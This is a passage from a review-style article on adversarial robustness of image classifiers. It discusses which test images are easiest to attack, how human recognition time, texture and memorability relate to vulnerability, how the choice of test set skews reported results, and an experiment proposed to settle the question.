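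To check whether non-robust features had returned, Crawford and colleagues rebuilt CIFAR-10 a second time, using the representation of the network trained on rebuilt images. The new images looked like the random images they had started from, as images rebuilt with a standard network do. If the network had relied on robust features, they should have looked like their new labels.

They attribute this to robust features being partly made up of useful non-robust ones. A dog's ear in a rebuilt image is a visible shape, but it also contains fine pixel patterns that predict "dog". Under standard training, a network can rely on these patterns instead of the shape, whereas adversarial training penalises it for doing so.

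## Which images are easiest to attack, and whether people find them hard too

Among test images that a network labels correctly, the same attack can change the labels of some but not others. In the linear example of the first section, the image with the higher score survived. That score depends on the network, but several groups have looked for signs of vulnerability in the image itself or in how people see it.

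### How long people need to see an image

In *Image recognition time for humans predicts adversarial vulnerability for models*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2022) sorted test images by how long people must see them to recognise the object. Models were more robust on images that people recognise quickly than on images that take several seconds, as measured by the area under the curve of accuracy against perturbation budget. Defences also improved robustness significantly more on the quickly recognised images.

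The area under a curve of accuracy against attack budget depends on both the network's initial accuracy and how quickly the attack reduces it. Networks make more mistakes on hard images even without an attack, so the curve for those images starts lower. Suppose accuracy falls in a straight line to zero at the same budget for both groups, from 90% on easy images and from 50% on hard ones. The area is then 1.8 times as large for the easy images, although the attack removes the same fraction of correct answers from both groups at every budget. Defences could help more on easy images partly for the same reason, because the network gives more correct answers there for a defence to protect.

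*How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same group, avoids this problem and describes the viewing-time experiment in full. The experiment used 2,500 images from ImageNet's validation set and 2,500 from ObjectNet, a test set of household objects that people photographed at home, with each image cropped around its object. Online participants saw an image for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds or for 10 seconds, followed by a pattern that interrupts visual processing. They then chose the object from a list of 50 names, with no time limit.

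The experiment had 2,647 participants. Seven people saw each image at each duration, and nobody saw the same image twice. After removing 229 images with faults such as wrong labels, Mayo and colleagues had 200,382 answers on 4,771 images. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which most viewers name the object correctly. An image counts as hard if most viewers name it correctly only at 10 seconds, although the design cannot show whether they needed one second or nine.

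Hard images are still recognisable. When 12 people repeated the test on 200 of the images in a laboratory, their accuracy at 10 seconds was close to 100%, about 10 percentage points higher than online.

Mayo and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and measured the smallest perturbation that fooled it on each image, leaving out images it misclassified without an attack. The images with long viewing times needed much smaller perturbations. The network also started to label them correctly later in training and settled on their labels in later layers. This is better evidence than the area under the curve, but it comes from one network. They cite the paper that introduced FGSM for the perturbation measure, and a stronger attack might change the sizes.

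The relationship is far from exact. A statistical model using all three measurements sorted images into three groups (up to 50 milliseconds, 100 to 250 milliseconds, or 10 seconds) with 47.7% accuracy. Guessing among three groups of equal size would give 33%. Mayo and colleagues also write that the measurements account for about half the variance in difficulty, but that does not follow from 47.7% classification accuracy.

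It is also unclear what makes an image slow to recognise. Hard images look atypical, with difficult lighting, partly hidden objects and sometimes blur. Yet the viewing time needed for recognition did not correlate with ImageNet-X, a set of human annotations of ImageNet images on 16 dimensions, including pose and lighting. Viewing time also differs from memorability, since a person may recognise an object at once but soon forget the picture.

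### Images chosen because they survive an attack

Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, identified robust images by attacking them, without human viewers. They downloaded 1,000 recent photographs from Flickr for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They kept the 434,337 that DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, three networks trained on ImageNet, all labelled correctly, and called these images easy. They then ran PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255. All three networks still labelled 15,554 of the images correctly, or 3.6% of the easy images.

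The resulting dataset has no images for 396 of the 1,000 classes, and seven or fewer for half of the others. Pestana and colleagues named it ImageNet-R, but it is unrelated to the set of artistic images of the same name that Zimmerli and colleagues used.

They also propose three scores for a test set:

- The adversarial robust dataset score (ARD) is the share of images whose predicted label stays the same under a given attack and budget.
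- The adversarial minimum perturbation score (AMP) is the smallest budget at which the attack changes the label of a chosen share of the images.
- The adversarial defence-friendly score (ADF) is the share of attacked images for which a given defence recovers the original label.

AMP, ARD and ADF all depend on the model and the attack as well as the images. Some of the published values are inconsistent. For ResNet-50 on robust images, the AMP value means that a budget of 0.03 changes 90% of the labels, but the ARD value means that 18% are still unchanged at 0.04. The pseudocode for ADF also leaves out the defence, which makes it identical to ARD, although the accompanying text states the intended definition.

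The next table compares 5,000 random ImageNet images with 5,000 from the robust set, with no defence applied. The DDN attack, like C&W, searches for the smallest L2 change that causes an error, but it takes fewer steps.

| Attack | VGG-16, random | VGG-16, robust | ResNet-50, random | ResNet-50, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 99.2% | 75.9% | 100% |
| FGSM, 0.01 | 4.1% | 83.6% | 7.4% | 100% |
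| FGSM, 0.04 | 4.6% | 79.2% | 9.6% | 100% |
| PGD, 0.01 | 0.0% | 54.1% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| PGD, 0.02 | 0.0% | 26.1% | 0.0% | 45.0% |
| PGD, 0.04 | 0.2% | 10.9% | 0.0% | 17.7% |
| DDN, 60 steps | 0.8% | 83.2% | 0.1% | 100% |

Pestana and colleagues selected the robust images because ResNet-50 classified them correctly under PGD at 0.01, so its 99.8% accuracy under that attack is expected. The results for VGG-16 are more informative because it wasn't used in the selection. It kept 54.1% accuracy on the robust images and 0% on the random ones. Three other networks not used in the selection, MobileNet, ShuffleNet and MnasNet, kept between 41% and 58% on robust images and 0% on a non-robust set. Robustness to small perturbations therefore transfers between networks to a considerable extent.

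The FGSM and DDN rows exaggerate how robust the images are. PGD at 0.02 fooled ResNet-50 on 55% of the robust images, so small adversarial changes to these images exist. DDN found none in 60 steps, even though it has no fixed limit on the size of the change, so its 100% must reflect a failure of the attack. The selection of robust images may have the same problem, because an image can pass the test either by being far from the decision boundary or because PGD stalls on it.

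Pestana and colleagues then asked whether texture distinguishes the two groups. They computed 72 statistics of how the grey levels of nearby pixels relate to each other, and used them to train simple classifiers to tell the robust images from an equal number of non-robust ones. The best classifier was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A ResNet-152 given the whole images reached 88.6%. The most useful statistic was dissimilarity, the average difference in grey level between nearby pixels. Images with higher dissimilarity were more likely to be non-robust.

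### Object Texture Intensity

Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, come to nearly the opposite conclusion about texture. They report that images are easier to attack if the main object is small, or if texture and contrast are weak. Their measure, Object Texture Intensity (OTI), combines the two:

OTI(x) = 1/(C · H · W) · ‖ object(x) ⊙ (f ∗ x) ‖₁

C, H and W are the number of colour channels, the height and the width. The filter f is a Sobel operator, which responds to changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels, and f ∗ x is its response across the image. The mask object(x) is 1 on the main object and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the mask and the filter response position by position. OTI is the total strength of the texture on the object, divided by the size of the whole image.

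If an object fills 40% of an image and the average filter response on it is 0.5, its OTI is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Halving the object's area without changing its texture, or halving its contrast, lowers the OTI to 0.1.

Liang and colleagues call the measure model-free because it does not use the classifier under attack or a substitute for it. The measure still requires locating the object, though, and for ImageNet they did this with another neural network that finds the most noticeable part of a picture.

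They give two reasons why low OTI should make an image vulnerable. First, a small or blurred object provides less information about its class, so the image lies closer to the decision boundary. Second, adversarial perturbations have much of their energy in middle and high spatial frequencies, and a strongly textured object has enough energy at those frequencies to withstand them. The second reason fits ImageNet less well than CIFAR-10, since Maiya and colleagues found that attacks on ImageNet networks relied on low and middle frequencies. A simpler reason, which also complicated the contrast experiments, is that a fixed perturbation budget is larger relative to a fainter object.

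Liang and colleagues ranked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images by OTI. They made adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 or on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, with an L-infinity budget of 10/255, and tested them on eight other networks. Attacks succeeded 13.4 percentage points more often on the 10% of images with the lowest OTI than on randomly chosen images. The difference was 12.2 points against adversarially trained networks. It fell to 6.8 points when the attacker had to produce one particular wrong label, even with a larger budget of 16/255. OTI predicted success best, followed by object size alone and then the texture of the whole image. All the results come from a single run.

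These gains probably overstate how well OTI predicts the effect of an attack. Under Liang and colleagues' formula, an attack succeeds whenever the network mislabels the attacked image, and they do not mention excluding images that it already mislabels. They also argue that small and faint objects are harder to classify, so some of the 13.4 points may be errors that would have happened without an attack.

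The two findings about texture may both be true, because the studies selected and attacked images differently. Pestana and colleagues used only images that three networks labelled correctly, which removes ordinary errors, and attacked those networks directly. Most of the attacks in the OTI study were made on one network and tested on another. A difference in how the studies measured texture seems a less likely explanation. Pestana and colleagues measured the whole picture, so a busy background might make an image fragile while a detailed object makes it robust, but Liang and colleagues found that weak texture went with vulnerability even when they measured the whole image. Running both measures on the same correctly classified images, under the same attack, would show which explanation is right.

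### How the choice of test images changes a result

Because attacks on ImageNet take a lot of computation, most researchers test on a sample of its images. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) measured how much the choice of sample affects the results. They used the 19,025 validation images that seven networks, including two vision transformers, all labelled correctly. They attacked each image on each network with PGD, C&W and MI-FGSM (repeated FGSM with momentum), and checked whether the altered image also fooled the other six. The L-infinity limit for PGD and MI-FGSM was large, at 38/255.

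They then drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 images each. Across these samples, success rates for the same attack and pair of networks differed by up to 12.5 percentage points. The average perturbation size differed by up to 1.01 in L2 and 0.03 in L-infinity.

The 12.5-point gap is about what chance alone would produce. If half of all attacks succeed, the success rate in a random sample of 1,000 images has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and the highest and lowest rates among 10,000 such samples should be roughly 12 points apart. Two samples picked at random would typically differ by only about 2 points, or by nearly 6 if each contained 100 images.

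Selecting images non-randomly can skew an attack's measured success rate far more. Ozbulak and colleagues added plain noise to the 19,025 images, or changed their contrast, within the same L-infinity limit. They call the 9,615 images on which at least one network changed its prediction fragile, and the other 9,410 hard, meaning hard to attack. When they made adversarial examples with PGD on ResNet-50 and tested them on VGG-16, 51% of the fragile images fooled it but only 15% of the hard ones did. Every network had labelled all of these images correctly beforehand, so ordinary errors cannot explain the difference.

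Low network confidence is a warning sign that takes less compute to measure. Ozbulak and colleagues divided the second-highest class probability by the highest, which gives a number near 1 when the network rates two classes as almost equally likely. For PGD, this ratio had a correlation of 0.58 with the number of successful transfers between networks and −0.64 with the L2 perturbation needed. Pestana and colleagues warn against relying on such a measure for single images. They found many non-robust images with a larger gap between the top two logits than robust ones had, which is compatible with a moderate correlation.

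Pestana and colleagues' results show how an unusual mix of images can affect a defence's score. Under PGD at 0.04, an undefended ResNet-50 kept its original label on 18% of robust images and 0% of non-robust ones. ResUpNet, a defence that cleans up the brightness of an image before classification, raised these figures to 77% and 27%. A better defence that reached 85% and 40% could still score lower overall than ResUpNet if its test set had a much larger share of non-robust images.

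| Test set | No defence | ResUpNet | Imagined better defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% robust, 10% non-robust | 16% | 72% | 81% |
| 20% robust, 80% non-robust | 4% | 37% | 49% |

Each entry is a weighted average. ResUpNet's entry for the upper test set is 0.9 × 77 + 0.1 × 27 = 72. If one paper tests ResUpNet on the upper set and another tests the better defence on the lower set, readers will compare 72% with 49% and choose the wrong defence. The mix also changes ResUpNet's apparent benefit, which is 56 points on the upper set and 33 on the lower. The percentages are probably too high, because the attack targeted the network without accounting for the defence.

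Pestana and colleagues write that some researchers have reported nearly 100% accuracy for a defence by hand-picking the images. A fair random sample does not fully solve the problem, because it reproduces whatever bias the full dataset has. By Mayo and colleagues' measure, images that people find easy account for almost 90% of measured performance on ImageNet and ObjectNet. ObjectNet has this bias even though its designers set out to collect more varied and less biased pictures. Mayo and colleagues recommend controlling for difficulty when evaluating attacks and defences. In the example above, separate figures for each kind of image would have shown the better defence ahead on both kinds.

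However, "easy" means something different in each of these studies. An image that people recognise at a glance can still be very easy to attack. Most benchmark images are easy for people, but only 3.6% of the images that three networks agreed on survived Pestana and colleagues' attack.

### Whether more human-like models are more robust

If images that are hard for people are also easier to attack, a network that processes images more as people do might be harder to fool. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) tests this by comparing 144 models on the same images. It uses scores from BrainScore, a library that measures a model's alignment, or similarity to biological vision. Neural benchmarks compare a model's internal activity with recordings from the visual cortex of primates, behavioural benchmarks compare its answers with people's, and engineering benchmarks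 measure its accuracy on tasks such as recognising distorted images.

For each model, Hoak and colleagues averaged the scores within each kind of benchmark and compared these averages with the model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet. The table gives R², the share of the variation in robust accuracy that a straight-line fit on the average score explains.

| Benchmarks | Budget 0.25/255 | Budget 0.5/255 | Budget 1/255 |
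|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 0.094 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| Behavioural | 0.057 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Engineering | 0.194 | 0.074 | 0.023 |

Average similarity to human behaviour explains about 6% of the variation at the smallest budget and essentially none at the largest. Even the largest budget is an eighth of the usual 8/255. Hoak and colleagues chose small budgets because larger ones would have left many of the models with almost no robust accuracy to compare. The links were somewhat stronger in an earlier version with 118 models, with R² of up to 0.13 for neural, 0.07 for behavioural and 0.27 for engineering benchmarks.

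Some individual benchmarks predict robustness better than these averages. In the earlier version, the six with the strongest positive correlations all concerned texture. Some of them tested whether a model responds to natural textures as the early visual areas of primates do. Others used pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as an object with the surface of a different one, and models that relied on shape tended to be more robust. Many behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness at the two larger budgets. The later version adds that models able to recognise objects whose overall structure has been broken up tend to be less robust.

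Hoak and colleagues somewhat overstate their results when they call the best benchmarks strong predictors. The colour scale on their chart of individual correlations has labels from −0.4 to 0.4, and a correlation of 0.4 explains only 16% of the variation. Their sample also includes some adversarially trained models and some trained to favour shape. If adversarial training increases both robustness and reliance on shape, the two will be correlated even if relying on shape doesn't protect the network.

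A model that imitates biology can also appear more robust than it is. The VOne networks have a first stage that simulates V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and earlier work reported that they resist attack. AutoAttack could not run on any of the seven VOne networks, apparently because their gradients were altered or hidden, so Hoak and colleagues had to leave them out. They suspect that the earlier results overestimated the networks' robustness.

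## Image memorability and vulnerability to attack

Memorability is how reliably people recognise an image they have seen before. Researchers treat it as a property of the image because people tend to remember and forget the same ones. One study has compared the clean accuracy of classifiers trained on memorable and on forgettable images. No known study has attacked such classifiers with PGD or C&W, although one may exist. Any link between memorability and adversarial robustness is therefore an inference from other findings, which support opposite conclusions.

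### The repeat-detection game

*Understanding and Predicting Image Memorability at a Large Scale* (Khosla, Raju and colleagues, 2015) introduced LaMem, a dataset of about 60,000 images scored for memorability using an online game. Participants watched a stream of images and pressed a key whenever they recognised one from earlier. Each image appeared for 0.6 seconds, followed by a 0.8-second blank. A session lasted about 4.5 minutes and contained 66 target images, which were repeated after 35 to 150 other images, and 30 fillers, which appeared once. Another 12 images were repeated within seven places to check that participants were paying attention. Khosla and colleagues discarded all results from anyone who missed more than a quarter of these repeats. They collected about 80 responses per target image.

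A common score for such a game is

memorability = (hits − false alarms) / responses

A hit is a key press when the image comes back, and a false alarm is a key press when it first appears. Suppose 100 people see each of two images. Image A gets 80 hits and 5 false alarms, so its score is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. Image B gets 85 hits and 30 false alarms, so its score is 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55. Image B has more hits, but many people think they have seen it before whether or not they have.

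MemCat, a dataset of 10,000 images of animals, food, vehicles, landscapes and sports, includes scores corrected for false alarms. They range from 0.14 to 0.98. LaMem's score is a hit rate without this correction, but with an adjustment for delay, because people forget more as more images go by:

hit rate at delay t = hit rate at delay T + α · log(t/T)

Here α is a negative number that is the same for every image. If hit rates fall by 3 percentage points whenever the delay doubles, an image that 74% of people recognise after 50 other images has an estimated hit rate of 71% after 100. The formula assumes that all images fade from memory at the same rate, so their ranking does not depend on the delay.

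To measure agreement, Khosla and colleagues split the participants at random into two groups and ranked the images by each group's scores. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.68 over 25 splits. Without the adjustment for delay, it was 0.67. When they put the short delays for an image in one group and the long delays in the other, the unadjusted correlation fell to 0.61, and the adjustment brought it back to 0.67.

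Photographs of people, striking events and central objects tend to be memorable, while natural landscapes tend to be forgettable. A collection of abnormal objects was among the most memorable in LaMem. Images that evoke disgust scored higher for memorability than most others, but a picture's attractiveness had little or nothing to do with its score.

Networks can predict these scores from the pixels. Khosla and colleagues took a convolutional network that already recognised objects and scenes and trained it further to output memorability. This network, MemNet, reached a rank correlation of 0.64 with people's scores on new images. Han, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *What Images are More Memorable to Machines?*, raised this to 0.69 with a ResNet-50 first trained on unlabelled images. They point out that this exceeds the human figure of 0.68, which is the correlation between two noisy sets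 of scores. A perfect predictor of the underlying memorability would have a higher correlation with one group's scores, about 0.82 (the square root of 0.68), so the predictors still make substantial errors on individual images.

### Distinctiveness within a set of images

MemNet and ResMem, a predictor that Needell and Bainbridge introduced in 2022, take one image at a time as input, with no information about the viewer or the other images in the game. Their success has helped persuade many researchers that memorability is intrinsic to an image, much like its brightness. Simpson, Wixted and Brady, in *Memorability as An Emergent Property*, a 2026 preprint, argue that it depends instead on how much an image stands out from the others in the set.

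The argument starts from REM, an established model of recognition memory that compares a test item with everything in memory. The model divides the probability of the observed match if the person had studied the item by its probability if they had not. Suppose a feature of a studied face matches memory with probability 0.9. If half of all other faces would produce the same match, the evidence is 0.9/0.5, or about 2 to 1. If the feature is a face tattoo that only one face in fifty has, the evidence is 0.9/0.02, or 45 to 1. Rare features therefore make an item easy to recognise, and common ones lead to false alarms.

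Simpson and colleagues ran this model on 26,107 artificial items, each with 49 randomly generated feature values. The features had no meaning and no built-in effect on memory. They drew 1,600 of the items and simulated 10,000 participants, who each studied 40 items and took a test with 20 old and 20 new ones. Some items were still consistently more memorable than others. An item's score, hits minus false alarms, correlated at −0.56 with its total similarity to the other items. Consistent rankings therefore do not prove that memorability is a property of the image itself.

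An obvious objection is that memorability persists when the context changes. In earlier work by Bylinskii and colleagues, photographs of amusement parks appeared either among other amusement parks or among houses, pastures and mountains, and the hit rates in the two contexts had a rank correlation of 0.60. Simpson and colleagues reply that their simulation also produces consistency across contexts. Large image collections contain more pictures of some things than others, so an item that is rare in the collection will be rare in most random samples from it. They also report experiments with people in which changing the similarities within a set reversed the ranking of images by memorability. That result is hard to explain if memorability is fixed, but rankings probably change much less in most cases, given the correlation of 0.60 between such different contexts.

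The dispute affects any attempt to choose training images by memorability. A photograph of a hamster may stand out in a stream of mixed photographs but look ordinary among the other hamsters in a training set. Its LaMem score measures how memorable it is in the mixed stream, so the score may not reflect how distinctive it is among the hamster images a classifier learns from.

### Classifiers trained on memorable or forgettable images

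*Unforgettable Lessons from Forgettable Images* (Jing, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured memorability within classes. It used 5,000 ImageNet images, 500 from each of ten classes: volcano, dog, phone, lemon, car, bird, palace, flower, jellyfish and teapot. Each stream showed images from only one class, so nobody could remember an image merely because it was the only one of its kind. Each image appeared for 1.2 seconds, followed by a 1.6-second blank, and target images were repeated after 8, 16, 24 or 32 images. In a pilot, participants recognised over 93% of repeats at shorter delays, while at delays beyond 32 images more than a third of participants detected no repeats. Of 3,263 people recruited, 2,000 passed the quality checks.

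The score for one response depends on the delay t and the longest delay, T = 32:

- if the person recognises the repeat, t/T;
- if the person misses it, −(T − t)/T.

An image's score is the average over its responses. Recognising an image after a long delay raises the score more than recognising it after a short one, and missing it after a short delay lowers the score more than missing it after a long one.

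For each class, Jing and colleagues put the 250 images with the highest memorability scores in one training set and the 250 with the lowest in another. They drew a third set at random from both, also with 250 images per class. They trained a ResNet from random weights on each set for 20 epochs (passes through the data) and tested it on ordinary ImageNet test images of the ten classes. Over five random seeds, the average clean accuracy was 0.80 after training on the least memorable images and 0.76 after training on the most memorable. Accuracy was also higher with the least memorable images than with the mixed set. The difference between the least and most memorable sets was largest for birds, at 16 percentage points. If all classes count equally, birds account for 1.6 points of the 4-point average difference.

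The order was the same in a different task, in which a network learned five classes and then one more at a time, while reviewing 20 stored images to avoid forgetting the earlier classes. Networks that reviewed the least memorable images forgot less and ended up more accurate.

Jing and colleagues suggest that typical, easily recognised images "foster robust, generalizable learning", but their evidence is accuracy on new, unperturbed images. They tested no adversarial attacks in these experiments.

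There is also a problem with the score. A hit and a miss at the same delay always differ by exactly 1, so the formula simplifies to

score = hit rate − 1 + (average delay / 32)

If every image has the same average delay, the score is the hit rate minus a constant, so the adjustment cannot change the ranking. Otherwise, images with longer delays score higher for the same hit rate. With delays spread evenly over 8, 16, 24 and 32, the average is 20 and the highest possible score is 0.625. Yet Jing and colleagues mention a teapot with a score of 0.78, which would need an average delay of at least 25. Their totals imply about 80 responses per image, and the average of 80 random delays should rarely exceed 22. Some images probably counted as memorable partly because they were repeated after longer delays.

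The delay cannot be the main source of the scores, because Jing and colleagues trained a network to predict them from the pixels, which contain no information about the delay. The predicted and actual scores had a rank correlation of 0.64. When Jing and colleagues divided the images by plain hit rate instead, the gaps between the training sets narrowed, but the least memorable images still gave the best network. Neither the original scores nor the plain hit rate subtracts false alarms, although participants wrongly reported a repeat about 15% of the time.

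Typicality is a more serious alternative explanation. Jing and colleagues found the centre of each class by averaging its images' ResNet features. In every class, images further from the centre tended to be more memorable, with a correlation of 0.21 for flowers and phones. This correlation is weak, but dividing a class in half by memorability would still put the more memorable half about a third of a standard deviation further from the centre, on average. The experiment did not control for typicality, so the 4-point gap could come from memorability, typicality or some other visual difference between the halves.

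Jing and colleagues also sorted images by memorability using a predictor trained on LaMem. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the resulting high- and low-memorability sets. The predictor's scores correlated at only 0.26 with the team's own within-class scores, so the two measures select largely different images. A low correlation would be expected if memorability depends on the surrounding set, as Simpson and colleagues claim, but errors in the predictor would also lower it.

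Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, since an attacker may leave an image unchanged. The network trained on memorable images therefore has a lower maximum possible robust accuracy, 0.76 instead of 0.80, but this difference has little effect on which network does better under attack. In the experiments on saturated and rebuilt images, robust accuracy changed far more than clean accuracy.

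### Reasons to expect more robustness

Earlier research summarised by Han and colleagues found that people remember images with one large, centred object better than images with several, and that bright, contrasting colours help. Given Liang and colleagues' findings on object size and contrast, a memorable test image might be harder to attack simply because the object fills more of it.

The evidence on contrast is inconsistent, however. *Correlates of Image Memorability in Vision Encoders* (Takmaz, Gatt and Dotlačil, 2025) cites several studies in which colour and contrast were only weakly related to memorability. If these studies are right, the case for robustness must rest on the object's size and position.

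Memorability might also be linked to robustness through speed of perception. The conference abstract *Highly memorable images are easier to perceive* describes an experiment that aimed to find how briefly an image can appear and still be detected. People saw either an intact image or a scrambled one and had to say which. The idea is that memorable images match visual patterns people have already learned. Mayo and colleagues found that fooling a network takes larger perturbations for images that people recognise quickly, so memorable images might be robust for the same reason. But telling a photograph from noise is much easier than naming the object in it, so an image that is easy to detect could still be hard to recognise.

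These arguments concern test images. Training on images with large, clear objects might help a network learn the objects' shapes and rely less on fine patterns in the background. Nobody has tested this with images chosen for their memorability, and the clean accuracies that Jing and colleagues measured do not support it.

### Reasons to expect less robustness

If memorable images are unlike others of their class, they could instead be more vulnerable to attack, because a network has few similar examples to learn from and the images may lie close to a decision boundary. *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks on atypical test images stayed near 10%, however well the networks fitted atypical training images.

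Takmaz and colleagues provide a second measure of unusualness, called reconstruction loss. They used two image–text networks, CLIP and SigLIP2, to turn each image into a list of 768 numbers. They then trained an autoencoder, a small network that learned to compress each list to 100 numbers and rebuild it from them. The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between the original list and the rebuilt one.

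Images with a higher loss were more memorable. The rank correlation on MemCat reached 0.58 for the best autoencoder, which had trained on the same 10,000 images. Takmaz and colleagues chose its size and training length partly by how strongly the loss correlated with memorability, so 0.58 is probably a little high. On LaMem, which the autoencoders had not trained on, the correlations were 0.45 with CLIP and 0.42 with SigLIP2.

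The loss measures how hard it is to rebuild a network's description of the image, not the image itself. Takmaz and colleagues also tested ViTMAE, a much larger network that fills in missing parts of a picture, with three-quarters of each image hidden. The correlation between its loss and memorability was at most 0.12, so an image with complicated pixels is not necessarily memorable. Unusual content for the collection seems to matter more, since an autoencoder limited to 100 numbers will do best on the most common kinds of image.

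Much of the correlation could also reflect differences between image categories. The table gives each category's average memorability score in MemCat and its patch uniformity, a measure of how similar the parts of an image are to one another in a network's representation.

| Category | Mean memorability | Patch uniformity |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.802 | 0.236 |
| Animals | 0.729 | 0.265 |
| Sports | 0.713 | 0.257 |
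| Vehicles | 0.695 | 0.191 |
| Landscapes | 0.526 | 0.354 |

Takmaz and colleagues found that memorability falls as uniformity rises, and they take this as a sign that complex, distinctive images are both harder to reconstruct and easier to remember. Landscapes fit this pattern because they are the most uniform and the least memorable category. The trend does not hold among the other four categories, where vehicles are both the least uniform and the least memorable.

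About 44% of the variation in MemCat scores lies between categories, judging by the category means and the spread within each category, and most of that is between landscapes and everything else. A correlation of 0.58 corresponds to 34% of the variation, so a measure that did little more than pick out landscapes could come close to that correlation. Among animal photographs, those whose SigLIP2 representation was closer to that of an average landscape also tended to be less memorable, with a correlation of −0.45. But because this result is about similarity to landscapes, it doesn't show whether reconstruction loss predicts memorability among ordinary pictures of animals. A classifier's training set usually has the same number of images in each class, so only differences within classes could matter there.

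"Simple" has different meanings in the two arguments. A photograph of a hamster on a plain background has a simple layout and an unusual subject. A photograph of a forest may contain thousands of leaves, but its parts look much alike and it resembles many other photographs. The hamster photograph is likely to be more memorable, and both sides can cite it as evidence.

### Images that networks remember

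A network's own memory for images might seem more relevant to attacks on networks than human memory is. Han and colleagues tried to measure it with a version of the repeat-detection game. One run works as follows:

1. Train a network on two sets of 500 images, A and B, to tell by how much an image has been rotated (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees). This exposes the network to the images without using their labels.
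2. Replace the last layer and train the network to tell set B, which it has already processed, from a new set C.
3. Give it the images in set A and record which ones it classifies as seen.

They repeated this 100 times with new sets B and C. An image's machine memorability is the share of runs in which the network classified it as seen. They scored all 58,741 images in LaMem this way, using a ResNet-50.

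Complex images were usually more memorable to the networks, whereas people often find simple images easier to remember. Among 13 image attributes, brightness and contrast were most closely related to machine memorability, with absolute correlations of at least 0.3. The number of objects had a correlation of less than 0.15, so if complexity means having many objects, there is only weak evidence that it makes images more memorable to networks.

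The scores are also noisy. They had a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.070. With 100 runs per image, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.047, so a little under half the variance may be random. The score counts only hits, so any image that the network would classify as seen even when it is new will appear memorable. Han and colleagues checked the procedure with held-out images, including unseen ones, and found that the resulting scores had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the originals. This is reasonable agreement, but the check does not correct each image's score for false alarms.

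Han and colleagues did not measure adversarial robustness either. Their results are mainly a reason not to assume that images people remember easily affect a network in a similar way. If machine memorability did predict robustness, contrast would be the first alternative explanation to rule out, since it changes the relative size of the perturbation budget. Machine memorability also differs from memorisation, which is a network's reliance on having seen a particular training example to label it correctly.

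### Why the correlations do not settle the direction

Both predictions link memorability to another property and that property to robustness. Such reasoning is weak unless every link is strong. For example, memorability has a correlation of 0.21 with distance from the class centre. Even if that distance were an excellent predictor of vulnerability, with a correlation of −0.9 with robustness, the correlation between memorability and robustness could be anything from −0.62 to +0.24. Typicality alone would push this correlation slightly below zero, but memorable images differ in other ways too, and the effect of a large central object could easily outweigh that of typicality.

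The studies also found these links in different sets of images. Jing and colleagues compared images within ten classes, Takmaz and colleagues compared images of hamsters with images of beaches, and Mayo and colleagues used cropped photographs of objects. If memorability depends on the set, a relationship found in one set may not appear in another.

As with the unusual dogs in the first section, memorability could also have opposite effects in test images and training images. Even if memorable test images are easy to attack, memorable training images might make a network more robust. They might also make it less robust by replacing ordinary images that resemble most of the test set.

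### An experiment that could decide

To settle the question, researchers could train networks that differ only in the memorability of their training images, then attack them all on the same test images. The 5,000 images that Jing and colleagues scored are probably too few. Even with CIFAR-10's 5,000 training images per class, Schmidt and colleagues' network was much less robust on test images than on training images. With 250 per class, an adversarially trained network might do so badly on new images that any effect of memorability would be hidden. Starting from a pretrained network would not cleanly isolate that effect, because the network would already have been trained on both memorable and forgettable images.

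Collecting enough scores would take a lot of participants' time but is feasible. At 80 responses per image, 50,000 images need 4 million responses. A session like Khosla and colleagues' yields 66 responses in 4.5 minutes, so the experiment would need about 61,000 sessions, or 4,500 hours, which is slightly less than LaMem required. Predicting the scores with a model would take less time, but the model's errors might depend on texture or object size, which the experiment has to control.

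The design could be as follows:

1. Choose broad classes with plenty of images, such as those in Restricted ImageNet. Run the repeat-detection game on one class at a time, with random delays that have the same average for every image, and score hits minus false alarms.
2. Within each class, pair every highly memorable image with a forgettable one of the same narrower kind, such as the same breed of dog. The two should also be about equally far from the class centre and similar in object size, texture and contrast. Drop images that have no partner.
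3. Put the memorable image from each pair in one training set and the forgettable one in another. Make a third set of the same size by choosing one image from each pair at random.
4. Train the same architecture on each set, once with standard training and once with adversarial training, using the same number of steps.
5. Repeat everything with several seeds, choosing a new random sample of the pairs each time.
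6. Attack every network with PGD and C&W on one common test set whose images also have memorability scores.

The distance from the class centre should be measured with a network that was not trained on these images. Jing and colleagues measured typicality in ImageNet photographs with a ResNet trained on ImageNet, which may have fitted the unusual ones. Matching images on distance should be practical, because the correlation of 0.21 means that distance leaves most of the variation in memorability unexplained.

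If Simpson and colleagues are right that distinctiveness is a large part of what makes an image memorable, matching for typicality removes some of the property under study. The experiment therefore also needs training sets of equal size and class balance chosen by memorability alone. These unmatched sets would show whether memorability is useful for selecting training images, whatever the reason, while the matched sets would show whether it contributes anything beyond typicality and texture. An effect that appears only in the unmatched sets would be due to the matched properties, which researchers could measure without memory tests.

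Choosing images by a noisy memorability score exaggerates the difference between the high-scoring and low-scoring sets, because some images score high or low by luck. The experimenters could check this by choosing the images using scores from half of the participants, then measuring the difference between the sets using scores from the other half.

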